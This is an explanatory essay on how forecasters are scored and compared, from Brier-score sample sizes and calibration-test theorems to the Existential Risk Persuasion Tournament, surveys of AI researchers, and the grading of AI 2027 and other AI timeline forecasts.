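Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening. Ann says 70% every time and Ben says 50%. Ann's expected Brier score is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) and Ben's is 0.25, so she is better by 0.04 per question on average. But she beats Ben by 0.16 when the event happens and loses to him by 0.24 when it doesn't. The standard deviation of the gap, a measure of how much it varies, is about 0.18, more than four times her average lead.

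After ten questions, Ann has a 65% chance of being ahead and Ben has a 15% chance. Otherwise they tie. A researcher might want an 80% chance of detecting Ann's skill, using a test that would favour her by luck only 5% of the time if the two were equally good. That takes

((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.183 ÷ 0.04)² ≈ 130

independent questions, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%.

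Ben is easy to tell apart from his opponent because his forecasts contain no information. If he were better, distinguishing the two would take many more questions.

| Ben's forecast | Ann's average lead | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 130 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 520 |
| 65% | 0.0025 | 2,080 |

Large differences in skill show up much sooner than small ones. If one forecaster says 90% and another says 10% about events that happen 90% of the time, a handful of questions is enough to tell them apart. Scores can therefore identify a terrible forecaster quickly, but they are slow to rank decent ones. If a site scored forty commentators, about two would pass a 5% test by luck even if none were better than the baseline.

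A person who makes five twenty-year forecasts a year needs 26 years to make 130, and the last ones resolve about 45 years after the first were made. By then the forecaster will probably have retired, and readers will have decided long before whom to believe.

Even 130 forecasts would be too few if they depended on the same assumptions. Someone who expected very cheap nuclear power in the 1960s would probably have been wrong about electricity prices, coal mining and desalination all at once. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.1, which is fairly weak, 130 questions contain about as much information as nine independent ones (130 ÷ (1 + 129 × 0.1)). More questions hardly help, because even a million would contain less information than ten independent ones.

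### Forecasts of extinction

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and another puts it at 3%. The first is then giving survival a 99.62% chance and the second a 97% chance, so if humanity survives, the result favours the first by a factor of only 1.03 (0.9962 ÷ 0.97). A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should then give the first a 50.7% chance of being right. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in the first forecaster's favour, the reader would have to see humanity survive about 112 such periods, each independent of the others.

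Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the second forecaster by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be left to use it. Forecasters normally expect their best Brier score when they report what they believe. But anyone who reads the scores for an extinction forecast must have survived, so the best score always goes to whoever said 0%, and a forecaster who believes 3% does better by lying. Catastrophes that leave survivors, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of the population, don't have this problem, but they are too rare to produce a track record.

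Investors also have trouble telling skill from luck. Foster and Vohra (2011) explain in *Calibration* that fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a huge loss. Suppose a fund earns steady fees by insuring other investors against a crash that has a 5% chance of happening each year. The fund has a 60% chance of ten profitable years in a row, and its record would look the same whether the manager understood the risk or ignored it.

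### Passing a test without knowing anything

Even over many questions, testing calibration may not expose an ignorant forecaster. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, if they may choose their forecasts partly at random.

One reason is that calibration doesn't require a forecaster to tell wet days from dry ones. Suppose it rains every second day. Someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but someone who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet one is far more useful, despite being slightly miscalibrated.

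The Brier score does distinguish these forecasters. Foster and Hart explain in *Proper Calibeating* (2026) that it is the sum of a calibration score and a "refinement" score, which depends on how well the forecaster sorts wet days from dry ones. Lower is better for both. The person who always says 50% scores 0 for calibration and 0.25 for refinement, while the person who says 10% and 90% scores 0.01 and 0.

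Foster and Vohra's theorem is more surprising than this example because it covers every possible pattern of weather, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the forecaster's method. If the method has no random element, he can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise, so her forecasts will be badly calibrated. If she chooses partly at random, he has to settle the weather without knowing exactly what she will say.

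The proof starts with the case where the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy. She could then calculate the true chance of rain each day and announce it, which would make her calibrated. The minimax theorem applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It implies that if she has a good reply to every known strategy, she also has a single random strategy that does as well against all of them, so she doesn't need to know which one the opponent is using.

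Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, applied the same kind of argument to a much broader class of tests, those that give a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and rarely fail a person who states the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster who knows how such a test works can pass it with the same high probability as someone who knows the truth.

A one-day test shows the tester's difficulty. Suppose the tester wants to fail truthful forecasters no more than 5% of the time. The tester can't fail someone who gives a 50% chance of rain, either when it rains or when it stays dry, because either rule would fail a truthful forecaster half the time if the true chance were 50%. An ignorant forecaster can therefore always pass by saying 50%. Over more days, the ignorant forecaster needs a cleverer, random method, but the tester still has to accept any forecasts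 that might have been true.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, describe the consequences for someone hiring an expert. Suppose Alice offers $1,000 for a set of forecasts and charges a $10,000 penalty if they fail a test that truthful experts fail 5% of the time. Bob knows nothing, but he can pass at least 95% of the time, so he can expect to make at least $500. Alice could deter him by raising the penalty above $20,000, but then a truthful expert with a 5% risk of failure would also expect to lose money.

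Few pundits choose their forecasts at random, and a pundit with only three resolved forecasts can look good by luck. The theorems show that passing a test is weak evidence of knowledge if the forecaster could have prepared for it and the tester knows nothing about the subject. They don't show that ignorant forecasters are as useful as informed ones.

Keeping the test secret doesn't help, according to Foster and Vohra, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones. Changing the scoring formula doesn't help much either. Foster and Hart prove that a method guaranteed to be calibrated on the Brier score is also guaranteed to be calibrated on every other proper score with capped penalties.

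Testers can do better if they already know something about the process. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (2013) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass when the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. But world politics isn't like this, because a war this year changes the chance of a war next year.

Testers can also ask for more than the forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni's test requires a complete theory, including what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. No random method is guaranteed to pass it. In practice, few people could write down a theory that covers every possible future. Foster and Vohra add that an ignorant forecaster could take an extremely long time to fail a related test.

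The calculations needed to fool a test can also be too difficult to carry out, even when a method exists. Foster and Vohra describe a fairly simple test, devised by Lance Fortnow and Vohra, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring very large numbers, which is thought to be impractical.

### Comparing rival forecasters

Finding the better of two forecasters is easier than deciding whether a single forecaster is good. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose testing two forecasters on the occasions when they repeat the same disagreement. Suppose one repeatedly puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% when the other puts it at 30%. In the long run, unemployment can't rise on both 40% and 30% of those occasions, so at least one forecaster must fail. If one of them knows the true probabilities, that one will pass, and the other will fail in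 all but a small set of possible worlds.

A researcher would still need about 136 of these disagreements to tell 30% from 40%, using the same standards as in the example of Ann and Ben. At one disagreement a month, that would take more than eleven years.

In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that the impossibility result disappears because the ignorant forecaster must compete with someone who knows the truth. They prove that a simple test can identify the informed forecaster to any desired precision within a fixed time. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), the test is based on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave it. For the two extinction forecasts, this ratio is 1.03 if humanity survives.

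These results assume that one of the forecasters is informed. If neither is, one will probably still score better, but that is no reason to believe either. Two ignorant forecasters can almost never both pass Feinberg and Stewart's stricter test, but some true experts fail it too. Foster and Vohra conclude that scores such as Brier's are good for comparing forecasters but can't prove that a forecaster knows the truth.

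Comparisons also become unfair if one forecaster can see the other's forecasts first. Foster and Hart describe "calibeating", which means using a rival's forecasts but correcting their calibration. For example, when Glenn Brier's weather forecaster gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Someone who noticed this could have waited for each forecast, said 50% on those days, and earned a better score without making any weather observations of their own. Organisers can prevent this by collecting everyone's forecasts before showing any of them.

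### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If long-range forecasts take too long to resolve, people could trust the long-range forecasts of whoever does best on short-range questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, let researchers test this idea. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered questions about both the next few years and the rest of the century, and were rewarded for accuracy and for persuading each other.

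By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it reports that the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public was only about as accurate as the bottom 3% of participants.

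Individual participants didn't beat two simple baselines, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, but it didn't beat the trend baseline.

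Both groups greatly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the outcome that occurred. The first three rows are benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for AI systems.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
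| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of these results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four probably happened mainly because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. If they count as a single surprise, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

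The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. On both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this helped them only on AI. Their better results there may partly reflect optimism about their own field.

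The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their long-range estimates of risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-range estimates to believe.

The tournament could have missed a real relationship between short-range forecasting skill and risk estimates, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's short-range scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. With 169 people, that is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, so the researchers would have had only about an even chance of finding it.

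More questions would help only if people who disagree about the distant future also disagree about the near future. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that participants who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Two people with these views could make identical forecasts for 2025 and receive identical scores, which would not help settle their disagreement about 2100.

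In four months of discussion, neither side changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. Participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. But the lack of agreement doesn't prove bias, since reasonable people can also disagree when the evidence is weak.

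The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

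### Scoring forecasters on agreement

Researchers who can't wait for an outcome can use reciprocal scoring, which asks forecasters to predict each other's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes randomly dividing people with excellent track records into teams and asking each team to predict another team's median forecast. The teams can learn within days how well they predicted each other's views on a pandemic 25 years away.

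The method relies on each team expecting the other to look for the truth. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that the most accurate answer then becomes a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too. But if everyone expects everyone else to put in no effort and say 50%, saying 50% also earns a perfect score. Forecasters could also secretly collude. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. They call agreement a "silver standard" and real outcomes the gold standard.

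There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works on short-range questions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned some forecasters to be scored on agreement with other forecasters and others to be scored on outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This suggests that people who try to predict other careful forecasters also think carefully about the question. But the researchers could check accuracy only because the questions resolved, so the experiment can't show that the method works on questions about 2100.

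Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for knowing what other good forecasters think, rather than for knowing what will happen. Suppose a forecaster has unusual evidence that a disaster has a 30% chance, but expects the other team's median to be 3%. If her score is the squared gap between her answer and that median, she expects a penalty of about 0.07 for saying 30% and none for saying 3%. She says 3%, and nobody learns about her evidence. If she can show the other team the evidence first, they may raise their forecasts, but the tournament's results suggest that persuading people is difficult.

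The method also gives good scores to people who make the same mistake. Suppose two teams of superforecasters had each given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and had correctly predicted each other's answers. Both teams would have had perfect reciprocal scores but Brier scores of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

### A misreported forecast of AI progress

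Readers can easily mistake a forecast about other people's opinions for a forecast about the world. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days and outperforms any human software engineer.

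The panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was closest to reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. But the institute's report initially said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

An expert's answer to this question depends on how likely they think rapid progress is and how they expect the panel to vote in each possible future. Suppose an expert thinks 80% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if progress were rapid, and 10% would choose it otherwise. An answer of 23% then implies about a 19% chance of rapid progress. If the expert instead expects 60% to choose it when progress is rapid and nobody to choose it otherwise, the same answer implies a 38% chance. An expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario in either case would answer 23% regardless of how likely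 they think rapid progress is.

The original report also left out that panelists would choose the closest of three scenarios. The rapid scenario could be the closest even if much of it hadn't happened.

The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the errors. Its researchers defended the question by arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. One also noted that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. These are fair points, but correcting the report can't show how the panelists understood the question. At least one said he had answered as though it asked for the probability of rapid progress. The institute could also have asked for that probability, which would have been harder to score but much easier to understand.

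## How forecasts of AI timelines and AI risk have gained and kept authority

A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing any job a person can. People have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and the early ones, including Herbert Simon's for 1985, failed. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 timeline forecasts. They found that experts contradicted each other widely, and they could not tell the experts' forecasts apart from those of non-experts or from older forecasts that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made.

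Twenty years is a convenient forecast because it is near enough to interest a funder and too far away for anyone to check soon. But an honest forecaster can also give much the same answer for decades. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year will always see an even chance of it within the next 14 years or so, whether the year is 1980 or 2010. Armstrong and Sotala's result shows that, until 2012, expertise was a poor reason to prefer a forecaster's date, but it doesn't show that AI was still far away at that point.

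Critics still use this kind of result against newer forecasts. In Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, Émile Torres says that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record". The article also mentions a 2012 study, apparently this one.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

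Respondents to each survey estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, their combined answers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates the third survey to October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

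Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) calculated the 2047 date from survey answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent gave three years with a probability for each. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement.

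The wording of the question had a large effect. Some respondents gave the probability that machines would reach this level by certain years, and their answers implied an even chance in 34 years, compared with 17 years for others who gave the year in which the probability would reach certain values. This 17-year gap is bigger than the 13-year change that made the survey famous. The change still seems real, because even the group with the later forecast in 2023 expected machines to reach this level sooner than the combined 2022 respondents had (34 years against 37).

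Another group answered a question about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their even-chance date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, it is hard to see why this should take 69 years longer. Grace and colleagues suggest that some people may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked to consider only feasibility. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND, when they describe the 2116 date as requiring "economic deployment".

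The researchers also seem to have revised their forecasts for the final goal more than for the steps towards it. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 it moved later. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since a task that people expect within ten years can't move thirteen years closer.

In early 2026, the RAND team still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. AI Impacts had run another in late 2024 but did not publish the results until 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Policymakers were therefore relying on opinions more than two years old in a fast-changing field.

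### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is probably the AI forecast that has been publicly graded in the most detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced it. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The writers included many numbers and dates because, they said, claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague".

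Many readers misunderstood the date in the title of AI 2027. In November 2025 the writers added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. Both can be true. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year. The title made the scenario easy to remember, but it also made the writers sound more certain than they were.

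In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. The table lists some of the predictions they checked.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
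| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The graders made at least one choice that lowered their own score. Averaging all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category and got a lower figure. Other choices were harder, such as which forecast to use when grading how fast AI was learning to do longer coding tasks. The speed was 104% of the forecast pace when compared with their model's intended path, but 66% when compared with the graph they had published, which contained an error.

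A pace score also treats every miss as a delay. If a scenario predicts something that will never happen, the score can only show a slower and slower pace. The grading also has no baseline, so it doesn't show whether *AI 2027* did better than extending the trends of 2024.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90%. But the AI Futures Project had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks. The SWE-bench prediction had been one of the worst, since the best score rose only 2.5 points from the starting 72%, while the scenario predicted a rise of 13. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but a track record has to include them. In the same review, the project admitted that the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, in which the Chinese government merges its AI projects, was mostly wrong.

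### Three other scorecards

A few people wrote *AI 2027*, but in late 2024 and early 2025 the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media, and half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results.

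| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
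| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, but they expected half as much revenue as the companies earned and about three times as much public concern as there was. The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% while the survey was still open, already above the median forecast up to then, and people who answered later knew that score.

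On a year of short-range questions, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. As in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-range accuracy didn't show whose long-range forecast to believe.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has the longest record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous ones. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of its 69 graded forecasts (48%) were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. With half credit for the partly right ones, the score is 57%.

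The writers never edit the original wording, and they count predictions that come true late as misses. For example, they predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, and they still count this as a miss although it happened later. However, they grade themselves, and they give no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. They reasonably argue that a coin flip is the wrong baseline because most of their predictions concern unusual events, but they don't offer a better one. They graded half of the latest ten predictions "partial", the category that gives them the most room to be generous.

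Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Two years later, a volunteer's scorecard judged three of the essay's eight main predictions to be on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Investment in AI had grown even faster than Aschenbrenner expected. He had also expected freely downloadable models to fall behind, but by mid-2026 the best Chinese ones trailed the leading American models by only three to six months.

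Aschenbrenner's claim could be read to mean only that the very best models would stay private, which was still true. The volunteer graded the broader claim because much of the essay's policy advice, such as guarding model designs as state secrets, depends on rivals not catching up soon. The volunteer also stated in advance what evidence would change the verdict. Most of the essay's boldest predictions have not resolved, so "on track" is a judgement about a trend and can't yet count as a correct prediction.

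### Company leaders and sceptics

The leaders of AI companies often promise rapid progress by a particular date. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by September 2026 and counted only one, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as a hit. It counted these four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
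- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to "join the workforce" in 2025.

Five forecasts are too few to judge anyone, especially as the site looks for the loudest ones. Altman's is also hard to grade because the answer depends on what he meant by joining the workforce. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that general-purpose agents struggled to find users that year, but noted that Anthropic's coding agent was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year by September.

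Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges company leaders' forecasts much more favorably. He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. A forecast that comes true a year late is a miss on AI Forecast Ledger but nearly right by Todd's standard. The stricter standard is better for a track record, but someone deciding whether to take AI seriously at all might have done well to listen to the leaders while allowing an extra year for their forecasts to come true.

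Most other forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026.

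The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought it would take 27 years for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and Todd reports that those surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help solve one by 2040. If that chance was spread evenly over the years, it implied about a 5% chance within ten months. In September 2026, ten months after the panel's results came out, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems.

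In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted this kind of progress, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus gave no probability, but if he meant 1%, his Brier score would be 0.98, almost the worst possible. In a 2022 essay, he made the better-known claim that deep learning was "hitting a wall". That claim is harder to score, because he could always say that progress will stall later.

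Most forecasters in Todd's comparison correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Sceptics of AI's immediate economic effects therefore did well, although sceptics of its abilities did badly. Giving all sceptics a single grade would be misleading, as would giving one to all optimists.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026. The table shows medians for Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

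| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Later than 2027 | 2030 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last change is bigger than it looks, because a superhuman researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder.

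One of the project's methods shows how much these dates depend on a few guesses. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's speed without AI. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the doubling time were eight months, the date would be June 2029.

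The doubling time came partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a constant bias would not affect the trend much, but nobody knows whether the bias is constant. They were encouraged that two other methods gave similar dates, but the same people had guessed the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

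The November change rested mainly on a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests, and it guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the extra speed. On those figures, AI alone would have made the models improve about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

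In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that under even their most aggressive model, such a large speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance of happening. They concluded that the model was wrong and that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The same month, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

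METR's figures are uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only 8%. METR also decided that extra computing power could not explain the faster progress, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as clients trust Gartner's, although METR published the range and acknowledged that it was guessing.

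### Definitions of artificial general intelligence

The AI Futures Project's milestones have exact definitions, but outsiders would find them hard to check. Nobody can observe whether a company "would rather" lose its engineers than its AI, and the company might not want to say. People can therefore disagree about whether a forecast came true even when it is precise.

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is widely used, but few people mean the same thing by it. Sarma and colleagues define it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. AI Impacts sets a much higher standard in its surveys, where it asks about every task. Others require the AI to have transformed the economy. One person could therefore say that AGI had arrived while another said it was decades away, even if they agreed about everything AI could do.

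This vagueness helps forecasters much as vague wording helped earlier pundits. A company can promise AGI to investors and choose the definition later. But differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about timelines. Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisations, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on a definition. They mostly disagree about whether current methods will keep improving, how fast AI could speed up its own development, and how quickly the economy would change.

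### Honest updates and moved goalposts

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, so a new date is not suspicious in itself. One way to tell an honest update from an attempt to change how the old forecast is judged is to ignore the new forecast and score the old one exactly as written. The update is honest if the forecaster accepts that score, but not if they say the old forecast meant something else or no longer counts.

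A change in a forecast should also follow from evidence that could have pushed the forecast the other way. It helps to ask forecasters for the probability that AI will arrive by a fixed date, instead of a median arrival date. A forecaster who expects a 5% chance of arrival each year gives AI a 51% chance of arriving within 14 years. If AI has not arrived after seven years, the chance that it will arrive by the original date has fallen to 30%, even though the median is still 14 years away. A forecaster who keeps saying "about 14 years" without admitting that the original date has become less likely is hiding a partial failure.

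The AI Futures Project passes most of this test. It left its old predictions online, published a low grade for them, and moved its dates in both directions. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) opens by reminding readers that the group had said it would do so. But the group had already replaced its "superhuman coder" milestone with the slightly easier "automated coder", which makes its 2025 and 2026 dates hard to compare.

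In August 2026 the group also announced that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The group deserves credit for disclosing this, but part of the difference between its April and August dates may come from the change in what it was forecasting. To pass the test fully, it would need to score the earlier forecasts on their original terms, including the delays.

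The *State of AI Report* passes this test more easily because it still counts a prediction that came true late as a miss. A company leader who said that AI would write 90% of code, and later explained that he meant only his own company's code, would fail. A sceptic who dismissed the idea of AI solving a great mathematical problem as fantasy, and later said that solving such problems had never required intelligence, would also fail. Either might have a good argument, but that argument can't change the score of the original forecast.

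### Reputation, and whether grading changed it

Most of these forecasters gained an audience before they had much of a record. The introduction to *AI 2027* mentions the writers' "experience at OpenAI" and "previous forecasting successes". Experience at a famous employer gives them presumed credibility. The mention of past successes is a claim to experienced credibility, but a track record would have to include the failures too. 凤凰网, a large Chinese news site, introduces Kokotajlo in its headline as a former OpenAI researcher, although his published grades were already available.

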